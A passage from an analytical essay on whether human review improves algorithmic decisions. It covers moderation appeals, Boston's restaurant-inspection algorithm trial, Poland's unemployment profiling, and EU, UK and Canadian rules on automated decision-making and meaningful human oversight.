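Appeals correct even fewer missed violations. For an appeal to correct one, somebody has to see the post, report it, learn that the platform left it up and care enough to complain. On Tumblr, people appealed against the handling of their reports only 161 times in the first half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Report Appeals*. Tumblr treated 159 as invalid and rejected the other two.

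Ordinary user reports also reveal violations that a platform missed. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a user reports it, without new evidence or a change of rules, it has admitted a miss. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta give an example with a million removals and 140,000 admitted misses. Recall, the share of violations the platform caught the first time, can't be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%, even if every removal was correct. It could be much lower, because nobody has counted the violations that users didn't report.

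A random audit would provide information that appeals leave out. If auditors re-judged 1,000 randomly chosen removals from platform B, they would expect to find about 100 mistakes, or 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. That would easily distinguish B from A or C, and it would take only a fiftieth as many reviews as the platform's 50,000 appeals. To estimate missed violations, auditors would also have to sample posts that the platform left up.

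An audit measures mistakes but corrects only those in its sample, so users would still need appeals. Auditors can also repeat the platform's misunderstandings. For example, if the rulebook is wrong about reclaimed slurs, the software, appeal reviewers and auditors may all approve the same wrongful removals. Reversals would then be rare and measured precision would be high. Outside reviewers could help by judging a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody contested.

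### Human judgement or a second look?

An appeal changes several things at once. The appeal reviewer may take more time, read the user's explanation or apply a more lenient standard. Some decisions will also change by chance, because competent reviewers often disagree.

Suppose the person deciding platform B's appeals is right 90% of the time. This reviewer restores 13,500 of the 15,000 wrongly removed posts, but also restores 3,500 of the 35,000 posts that broke a rule. The reversal rate is 34%, and about one reversal in five is a new mistake. The review still produces a net reduction of 10,000 errors. But software with the same accuracy would help just as much, so a high reversal rate isn't evidence of any specifically human ability.

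Platforms often reverse their decisions before an outside body has judged the case. User Rights, one such body, sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Eder and colleagues report that this settled 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. The platform may have learned something from the explanation, looked more carefully or decided that the case wasn't worth contesting. The figures don't show whether a person or software reconsidered it.

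Adding another human check doesn't always help. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta cite research by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2019) on decisions about US veterans' benefits. The agency randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for quality review, but the review had no appreciable effect on how often the appeal court sent cases back. Those cases involve higher stakes and more complicated rules than most moderation, but they also tested a second review by people.

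*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes an LLM system that helps decide appeals on an e-commerce platform. Its test data include 27 real appeals, 19 of them successful. Successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, such as checking a document, compared with 2.0 for the others. This suggests that further investigation matters more than rereading the case. The test compared the system's suggested checks with those human reviewers had recorded, so it can't show that the system would find mistakes the reviewers missed. It also included too few cases to show whether a second review by AI is as good as one by a human.

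None of these reversal figures shows whether the corrections come from human judgement or simply from a second look. A platform could test this by randomly assigning appeals to a person or an LLM, with or without the user's explanation. In the EU, it could have qualified staff decide the complaints as usual and record the LLM's answers without acting on them. Independent reviewers who didn't know the source of each answer would then judge the cases where the answers differed. If the LLM did as well as the person, the second look would explain the corrections. If both did well only when they had the user's explanation, the corrections would be due mainly to that explanation.

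## Do public officials improve on algorithms in routine decisions?

In one of the few field tests of a routine public decision, officials chose worse than a simple formula. In 2016 Boston's restaurant inspectors received lists drawn up partly by algorithms. The algorithms were better than the inspectors at finding kitchens with violations, but the inspectors could ignore the lists and often did. Officials elsewhere have accepted almost every recommendation, so how often officials override an algorithm depends a lot on how much effort it takes to disagree.

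### Three ways to choose a restaurant

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the Boston pilot. An earlier draft with the same title, by the same five researchers (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), gives the detailed figures. Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who had to visit every restaurant in their ward at least twice a year. They reached only 40% of them, so it mattered which ones they chose. A violation counted for 1 point if it was a building defect, 2 if it was more likely to contaminate food, and 5 if it posed a direct risk of illness, such as poor refrigeration.

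The pilot ran for four two-week periods in February and March 2016 and compared three ways of choosing.

1. **The inspector's own choice.** Each inspector ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them.
2. **A simple average.** Software ranked restaurants by their average violation points in past inspections.
3. **A random forest.** This kind of model averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used past inspections as well as reviews, star ratings and other data from the review site Yelp.

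The random forest came from a public contest that more than 700 people signed up for. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing City Government*, tested the entries on 364 inspections carried out after the contest closed. Those inspections found 3,604 violation points. The researchers estimated that the same number of visits would have found 5,406 points with the winning algorithm and 4,756 with the runner-up, gains of 50% and 32%. Boston chose the runner-up because it was easier to run in-house, according to Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*

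In each period, every inspector received a single list that mixed the top restaurants from all three methods in random order. The city asked inspectors to work down the list and called this a "new way of doing inspections". It said that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but didn't say that an algorithm had picked them, which made algorithm aversion less likely. The lists were too long to finish, and inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on them.

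### What the inspectors found and what they skipped

The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

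Restaurants that only an algorithm picked had over 70% more violation points than those that only an inspector picked. The gap was about 60% if restaurants picked by both an inspector and one of the algorithms also count as inspectors' picks. The simple average did almost as well as the random forest, but the margin of error was about four points either way, so the pilot could have missed a real difference.

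Inspectors were half as likely to visit an algorithm's pick as one of their own, and nearly all of them showed this preference. They made 280 visits to the restaurants in the table and found an average of 9.2 points. If they had made all 280 visits to restaurants an algorithm had picked, the average would have been about 13, or 40% more, provided the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited.

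That condition may not hold because of the selective labels problem: inspectors may have skipped kitchens they knew were clean. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors also visited restaurants further down the algorithms' rankings. Inspectors could still have had private knowledge of which kitchens were clean, but it would have to be very accurate. For the random forest's picks to be no dirtier on average than the inspectors' own, the picks that inspectors skipped would need to average about 5 points, less than half the average for the picks they visited. Inspectors who could identify clean kitchens that well should also have been able to find dirtier ones for their own lists.

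The results also rely on violations recorded by the same inspectors who chose where to go. Jin and Lee found that recorded violations depend partly on how strict the inspector is and whether they have visited the restaurant before. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel in which inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. At that rate, they would cite about 15% fewer violations on the sixth visit than on the first. Even if inspectors had left all their own picks until the end of the day, this decline could explain only a small part of the gap.

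### Did the inspectors have other goals?

The city had asked inspectors when they intended to visit each restaurant, not how many violations they expected to find, so their rankings may have reflected convenience or other duties as well as risk. When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the lists, the most common answer was that the lists ignored distance. If right, this would be a good reason, because an inspector who spends less time driving can visit more kitchens.

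The draft tests this explanation and three others.

- **Travel.** The nearest algorithm pick that an inspector left unvisited was often closer than the restaurant the inspector went to next.
- **Overdue visits.** The inspectors' picks had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple average's picks and 153 for the random forest's. Chance could explain these differences.
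- **Serious violations.** Inspectors found about 1.5 violations of the most serious kind at each restaurant picked by an algorithm, and 1.1 at each of their own picks.
- **Popular restaurants.** The inspectors' picks did not have significantly more Yelp reviews, so there is little sign that they were protecting larger numbers of diners.

The strongest argument for the inspectors' choices is that they visited restaurants that were more overdue. But even if that difference is real, they gave up about 5 violation points per visit to reach restaurants that had waited two to four weeks longer. The published article is slightly more favorable to the inspectors than the draft. Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but conclude that the inspectors didn't achieve those goals substantially better overall.

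The inspectors may have trusted rules of thumb that no longer helped. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older or cheaper businesses. The restaurants the inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for those selected using the simple average and 1.7 years for those selected using the random forest. Most of the other differences were small, so this explanation is tentative, but it fits the fact-checking experiment in which people gave too much weight to their own impressions. Friendships with restaurant owners are a less likely explanation because Boston moves its inspectors to new wards every two years.

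Boston explored data-based targeting for a few more years, then dropped it. The department went back to choosing restaurants to inspect using only the number of inspections it owed and complaints about specific incidents.

### What other inspection departments do

Leaving the choice to inspectors, as Boston does, is common. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go, including some that had tried using data to prioritise inspections.

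The draft covers 29 departments, responsible for 37 cities, in more detail. About three-quarters were behind on their inspections. Seven used data in some way to choose which restaurants to inspect, and those that had tried sophisticated methods had since replaced them with simpler ones. Most departments that didn't use data thought they lacked enough of it or the expertise to analyse it. But every department had records of past inspections, which are all that Boston's simple average required.

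Managers defended discretion mainly by saying that inspectors have information that an algorithm lacks. One gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and may become less careful once the season starts. This is like Professor Glotz's broken leg, except that baseball schedules are public and a programmer could add them to the algorithm. Two departments also said that inspectors are less likely to burn out if they choose their own routes, a benefit that violation counts don't capture.

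Discretion also meant that many inspectors never used the software. In one department, 14 of 36 inspectors had never used the software's recommendations and only four used them every week. The department had reported that one of its earlier algorithms, based on Twitter posts, was 64% more effective than inspectors.

A trial in Las Vegas tested a similar algorithm but avoided Boston's main problem, because inspectors didn't decide which of the algorithm's picks to visit. *Equity in the Bureaucracy* (Ho, 2017) describes software that looked for people who had posted on Twitter near a restaurant and seemed to have an upset stomach within the next few days. The health district sent inspectors to pairs of restaurants, one flagged by the software and one chosen for comparison, without telling them which was which. Over 142 inspections, the flagged restaurants averaged nine violation points and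 the others six. Ho warns that busy restaurants attract more posts and may give inspectors more to find, so a list of popular restaurants might have done as well.

### Which neighbourhoods get the inspections

An algorithm can find more violations and still distribute inspections unfairly. Ho used data from King County, which includes Seattle, to examine proposals to target restaurant inspections using online reviews. Of about 11,500 establishments with permits, Ho could match only around 6,000 to a Yelp page. School cafeterias and nursing homes generally have no reviews. The 100 most-reviewed restaurants had over a quarter of all reviews, and the most common number of reviews was zero.

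Restaurant reviews were plentiful in central and north Seattle but much scarcer in areas with more Asian, Hispanic or foreign-born residents. Ho concludes that using reviews to target inspections would move them away from those areas. Restaurant owners there might welcome fewer penalties, but their customers would have less protection.

Ho's data show where the reviews are, but not where a particular algorithm would send inspectors. The content of reviews can have the opposite effect. One proposed algorithm associated words such as "pho" and "ramen", and Vietnamese, Thai and Mexican cuisines, with more violations. Ho argues that a public agency that targeted restaurants this way might break discrimination law. Glaeser and colleagues reported in 2019 that both of Boston's algorithms were also more likely than the city's inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisines. The simple average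 didn't use Yelp, so leaving out online reviews would not have solved this problem.

Inspection records are also biased. One King County inspector gave Asian restaurants an average of 35 extra violation points but was about as strict as colleagues when inspecting other restaurants. Ho can't tell whether this inspector was too harsh or others were too lenient. But an algorithm trained on these records could keep sending inspectors back to restaurants that had a strict inspector in the past and miss violations that lenient inspectors ignored.

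Supporters of algorithms reply that a city can change what an algorithm optimises for. In *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser and colleagues point out that algorithms are extremely literal, so a city should state all its goals and score the algorithm on them. The Boston pilot already prevented one of the effects that worried Ho, because its algorithms ranked restaurants within each ward and so couldn't move inspectors between neighbourhoods.

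A city could also adjust for strictness by subtracting each inspector's average from the scores they give. Suppose one restaurant received 14 points from an inspector who averages 12, and another received 9 from an inspector who averages 4. The second restaurant should come first because it is 5 points above its inspector's average, while the first is only 2 points above. This works only if the two inspectors usually visit similar restaurants.

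Correcting one disparity can make another worse. When Ho adjusted King County's restaurant grades for inspectors' strictness, differences between neighbourhoods that were due only to the inspector shrank, but the gap between Asian and other restaurants grew. Changing the goal also can't provide data on restaurants that nobody reviews or inspects, so a city would still need some random inspections.

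### When officials follow the advice

Boston's inspectors gave the algorithms too little weight, but officials can also give them too much. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research in which police followed incorrect advice from an algorithm they were supposed to oversee, and other research in which US judges regularly rejected algorithms' advice and usually made worse decisions as a result. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in borderline cases. These are high-stakes decisions about people's liberty, but they show that advice can influence officials who are free to reject it.

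Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for two possible biases in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, given a prediction about the teachers and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The researchers took this as evidence against automation bias, but the comparison can't show whether people trusted both kinds of advice too much.

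The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, who showed no such pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Officials may also be more careful in a survey than at work. The experiments give good reason to check for selective adherence, but they don't show that it is common among officials.

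From 2014 to 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people who registered at job centres into three groups with different access to training and other employment programmes. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the algorithm used 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and the main obstacle to finding work, and scored each from 0 to 8. About 2% of people were in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The algorithm was supposed to advise a clerk, who would make the final decision.

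The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that investigated the system, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. This limits how many mistakes they could have corrected. If the algorithm had put 10% of people in the wrong group, changing 1% of profiles could have corrected at most a tenth of those mistakes.

Clerks may have accepted the algorithm's result less often than the official rate suggests. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who adjusted the profile by entering different answers in the interview would change the result without recording an override.

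The low rate may reflect rules that made it hard to change someone's group and a shortage of staff at job centres, rather than trust in the algorithm. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as influences on how Polish clerks supervised the system. The contrast with Boston supports this explanation, since an inspector there could reject a recommendation just by driving somewhere else, while a Polish clerk had to change a result that the computer had already produced.

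Decisions about support for unemployed people are borderline low-stakes. The profile didn't determine who received unemployment benefit, which only 17% of registered unemployed people got in 2012. But someone placed in the wrong group could miss a training course and spend months longer out of work, and correcting the profile later would not make up for that time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025) that the government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it breached data protection standards.

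### Sorting replies to public consultations

Errors usually matter less when an algorithm organises information for officials than when it decides what a person receives. The UK government's Consult tool uses an LLM to identify common themes in replies to public consultations and sort the replies accordingly. In May 2025, the government said that Consult had produced "nearly identical" results to officials on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had more than 2,000 replies. As with moderators, interpreting this result requires knowing how often two officials agree with each other, since one could file a complaint about an untrained beautician under training and another under safety or enforcement.

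In October 2025, the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per reply, so they can't have reread them all. They could still have caught a badly chosen theme or checked a sample, which is probably a better use of their time because one bad theme can affect thousands of replies. They would have found it harder to notice an unusual reply in the wrong group, even if it contained the consultation's most useful suggestion.

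### The case for high public returns

Ludwig and colleagues argue that governments could get very high returns from well-built algorithms. They measure the return as

ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC),

where ΔW is the benefit to the people affected, ΔE is the cost of building and running the algorithm, and ΔC is what the government saves or collects in extra tax. If ΔC is larger than ΔE, the policy pays for itself and they call the return infinite. Other measures, such as a ratio of benefits to costs, would give a large but finite figure.

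The workplace safety regulator in the United States, for example, targets inspections using the number of recent injuries at each workplace. One estimate is that an algorithm could choose workplaces better and prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries, which would be worth $844 million to workers. At an average federal tax rate of 24.8%, the workers' extra earnings would bring the government about $209 million. The algorithm would probably cost less than $10 million, and certainly no more than a few tens of millions.

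This calculation assumes that inspectors follow the algorithm, which Boston's inspectors often didn't. In a separate calculation about bail, Ludwig and colleagues assumed that judges would achieve only a quarter of the algorithm's potential benefit. If the same were true of safety inspectors, the government would still collect about $52 million. If they ignored the algorithm completely, the government would have paid for software that prevented no injuries.

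Another of their examples is a randomised trial in which an algorithm decided whether college students needed remedial classes. The algorithm cost $140 per student but saved the government $230 and the student $150, without lowering pass rates. This is stronger evidence that an algorithm can pay for itself. However, the algorithm replaced a rule based on test scores, so the trial doesn't show that it was better than an official's judgement.

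The argument applies only to algorithms carefully built around what policymakers want, and preferably tested thoroughly. Ludwig and colleagues chose their examples to show what is possible and don't claim that algorithms usually do better than other policies. They want governments to fund more development and trials before adopting algorithms widely, partly because nobody knows in advance how officials will respond. An algorithm may also become less accurate as conditions change, or fail to work in another city.

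A large city can also recover the cost of building an algorithm much more easily than a small suburb can. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that New York's bail algorithm cost about $4 million. Restaurant inspection may be an exception, since a small department could calculate a simple average like Boston's in a spreadsheet, though it would still have to persuade its inspectors to use the average.

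## When does the law require a person to decide, and what does that achieve?

The law rarely requires a person to make a low-stakes decision. The European Union, the UK and Canada reserve their strictest rules for decisions that seriously affect someone, although their thresholds differ. Where the law does require human involvement, the benefit depends on whether the person has enough authority, information and time to disagree with the software.

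### Europe's threshold and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face certain decisions that software makes alone. The right covers only decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The order of stories on a homepage normally has no such effect, so a news site can leave it to an algorithm.

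Even above the threshold, Article 22 lets software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 22 therefore often provides for a human to review a decision after software has made it, rather than requiring a human to make it.

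In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this rule. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected to moving away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a later draft discussed by member states omitted the change. Article 22 therefore looks likely to survive unchanged.

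An algorithm that only supplies a score can also fall under Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and provides the scores to lenders. When someone challenged SCHUFA after a lender refused them a loan, the agency argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies on it "in a decisive way", as Spain's data protection regulator puts it in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it hadn't calculated it.

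Under this ruling, whether a recommendation counts as a decision depends on how people use it. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. But the Court of Justice didn't specify how often people must follow a recommendation for it to count as a decision. Careful reviewers will also accept nearly everything a very accurate system recommends.

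### The UK and Canada

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The threshold is much the same, but software may now make most significant decisions alone. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A stricter rule remains for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Software can make those alone only with the person's explicit consent, or if a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

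Canada's rules bind federal departments, not private platforms, but they sort decisions by seriousness in more detail. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, from Level I, where effects are usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are often irreversible. Under the 2023 text, software could decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this division and added that people should help with quality assurance at the lower levels and be able to override the system there.

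A Canadian government department can't avoid the Directive on Automated Decision-Making by having an official sign off each decision. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also applies when software only gives an official a score, summary or recommendation. The directive doesn't cover spam filters or checks for empty form fields, because these either don't affect anyone's rights or interests or don't replace anyone's judgement.

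The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that departments fill in to find a system's level. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A project with 95 points, or 56%, is at Level III, so an official must make the final decision. But if the department scores at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. That leaves about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, and software may decide alone. Departments are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which makes a system look safer if the question is about risk. A tool that sorts work on benefit claims scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

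### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how developers build a system as well as who makes a decision. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Ordinary content moderation and news ranking aren't on the list, although the European Parliament had wanted to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks.

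These oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

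### One photograph and one trader's account

Suppose a platform's software removes a photograph that a hobbyist posted, then closes the account of a self-employed baker who takes orders through the platform. The rules would probably apply like this:

| Rule | Removing the photograph | Closing the baker's account |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software can decide alone | A person must take part unless an exception applies |
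| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Software can decide alone | Software can usually decide alone, but the baker can obtain human intervention |
| Canada's directive, if a federal department ran the platform | Level I: software can decide alone | Level III: an official must make the final decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The baker's protection depends partly on whether the bakery is a company. The GDPR protects people, so a company would have no rights under Article 22, even though it would lose the same sales. The platform might also argue that automatic closures are necessary for its contracts with users. If that argument succeeded, the baker would get a human review only on request. Both users could complain under the Digital Services Act, which doesn't let large platforms decide complaints using software alone.

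Courts can consider what an account is used for. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had made an automated decision with a significant effect when it restricted the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, used for work. The effect of the same restriction on a hobbyist's account might not have counted as significant.

Small decisions can also add up to a large one. Many platforms close an account after several violations. Software might remove three of the baker's posts without anyone checking, which the law allows because each removal is a minor decision. If a reviewer then sees only "three violations" and approves the closure, they are relying entirely on those unchecked removals. By the logic of the SCHUFA ruling, the software may have already made the real decision. The review would add little unless the reviewer looked at the three posts.

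### What makes human involvement meaningful

These rules can still cover a decision that a person has signed off. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in 2019 that Article 22 applies when someone has merely "rubber-stamped" the software's answer. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took the same view of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud, because it considered the human involvement little more than symbolic.

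The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a more demanding definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, not a formality. A conscientious reviewer whose overrides are wrong more often than right would not meet this definition. Most legal tests are easier to meet because they concern what the reviewer can do and does, and don't require proof that the decisions got better.

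Reviewers first need authority to disagree. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), which summarises the EDPS's advice, says operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. The design of a form may also discourage disagreement. If a moderator can approve a closure with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, approving becomes routine. The law firm DLA Piper warns that this imbalance can turn a recommendation into a decision when there are many cases. A platform could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason for either choice.

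Reviewers also need information beyond the algorithm's answer, because someone who sees only a risk score of 0.94 has nothing to compare it with. The Dutch regulator's guidance of July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In the baker's case, the reviewer would need to see the removed posts, the customers' messages and the baker's explanation.

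Time limits how many decisions a person can properly review. If reading that material takes five minutes, a reviewer can handle 96 closures in eight hours. A reviewer assigned 400 a day cannot review them properly, even if the platform's policy requires it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work.

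An organisation can test whether reviewers are checking recommendations by adding some that it knows are wrong. The checklist also suggests doing this where it won't harm anyone. Suppose a platform adds 50 plainly wrongful closures to a reviewer's queue and makes sure none takes effect. A reviewer who rejects 45 is checking, and one who rejects five is mostly approving. The ordinary override rate doesn't distinguish the two as well.

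The UK's Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not qualify if someone could have stepped in but never looked at it. For ordinary organisations, ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, so the standard could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

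### Reasons for a human decider besides accuracy

A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy might still be worth having for other reasons, such as making somebody answerable for the decision. But the person who clicked "approve" is often the wrong one to hold responsible, especially if someone else chose the software and set the workload. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) propose attributing an automated decision to the organisation that operates the system, which couldn't disown the decision just because software made it. This would make the organisation answerable without adding a reviewer. A reviewer can even obscure responsibility if managers blame them for a fault in the system.

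People also expect reasons. A person can explain a decision and respond to what the user says, but a moderator with a minute per case may only pick a reason from a menu, which software can also do. It is more useful to require a reason specific enough to contest. Canada's directive requires a meaningful explanation whenever a decision above Level I denies someone a benefit or service, whether an official or software made it.

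The argument from mercy is harder to answer with better software. A photograph of a mastectomy scar may break a nudity rule as written, and a baker may miss a deadline to confirm an address because they were in hospital. A person can see that applying the rule would be pointless or cruel. Developers can add exceptions for cases they foresee, and LLMs can recognise some they didn't, but someone still has to decide when a rule should not be applied.

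Platforms often leave moderators little room for mercy. If managers audit moderators against the written rules, as they did at Facebook's contractor in Arizona, a merciful decision can count as an error. A platform that wants to allow mercy has to let moderators record "breaks the rule, but leave it up" as a correct answer. It should then check who benefits, because moderators may be kinder to users who resemble them or write persuasively.

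### Do people accept human decisions more readily?

People seem to prefer a human decider mainly when a decision calls for judgement about a person. Min Kyung Lee reported in 2018 that people who read about decisions at work considered an algorithm as fair as a manager at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. In 2021 Rosanna Nagtegaal found a similar pattern among public employees, who were comfortable with an algorithm handling travel expenses but thought a manager was fairer for performance reviews.

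Experiments on moderation give little evidence that people want a human to remove posts. Gonçalves and colleagues asked 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal about the removal of comments containing hate speech or profanity. Participants considered removal by an algorithm more transparent than removal by a person, especially when nobody gave a reason. Pan and colleagues showed Facebook users in the United States several moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

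These studies asked people about imagined decisions or other people's posts, and someone who has just lost an account may feel differently. They still suggest that making decisions more acceptable to users is a weak reason to have a person review every post removal. It is a better reason to have a person decide whether to close the baker's account, because that decision resembles a judgement about someone's conduct.

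### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In a 2021 paper, Green surveyed 41 such policies and objected that they depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people can't do reliably. The rules then give false assurance. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official takes the blame when it goes wrong.

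*When is a decision automated* describes a UK visa algorithm that the government defended by saying the tool did not make the final decision. The EDPS warns that both organisations and the people affected may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch every anomaly.

Reviewers who correct some of a program's errors could still leave people worse off if their presence makes managers rely on the program more. Suppose a platform doesn't fully trust its software, so it lets the software close only 1,000 accounts a month. Of those closures, 100 are wrong. The platform then adds reviewers who catch a fifth of the wrongful closures and make no mistakes of their own. Reassured, managers let the software close 5,000 accounts a month. If the error rate stays at 10%, 500 closures are wrong and the reviewers catch 100, so 400 people wrongly lose their accounts each month instead of 100.

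Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Canadian departments must publish their impact assessments before a system goes into use, but they score themselves. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. Neither rule requires an organisation to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

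The experiments on human judgement support Green's premise more strongly where people review every recommendation than where they review only the cases the software is unsure about. Green's remedy would be excessive for the smallest decisions, since a public vote on every spam filter would be a greater burden than the mistakes it prevented. But a proportionate version is practical. Boston could have justified its simple average with a spreadsheet of past inspections, and a trial of how inspectors responded would have revealed the main weakness.

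### Overseeing the system instead of each case

Some of Green's critics could reply that people can oversee a whole system, rather than check each decision, by watching how it performs and changing or stopping it when it goes wrong. The EDPS's checklist includes much of this: records of every override, regular internal audits, independent outside audits, and authority for operators to halt the entire system without fear of punishment.

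Auditing a random sample suits low-stakes decisions because software often repeats the same mistake. If auditors check 500 random removals a day on a platform where 10% of removals are wrong, they will usually find between 37 and 63 mistakes. If a bug doubles the error rate, as one roughly did at Meta in late 2025, they will find about 100 and know within a day that something has changed. A moderator who handles individual appeals might see only a few more complaints than usual. Once engineers find the bug, the platform can restore every post it affected, including those whose authors never appealed.

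The checklist's example of a sampling rate is 10% of decision logs. For TikTok's actions in the second half of 2025, that would mean about 26 million checks. A platform needs far fewer, because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share of decisions it covers. A random sample of 10,000 would estimate a 10% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, though the platform would need separate samples to compare languages or types of content.

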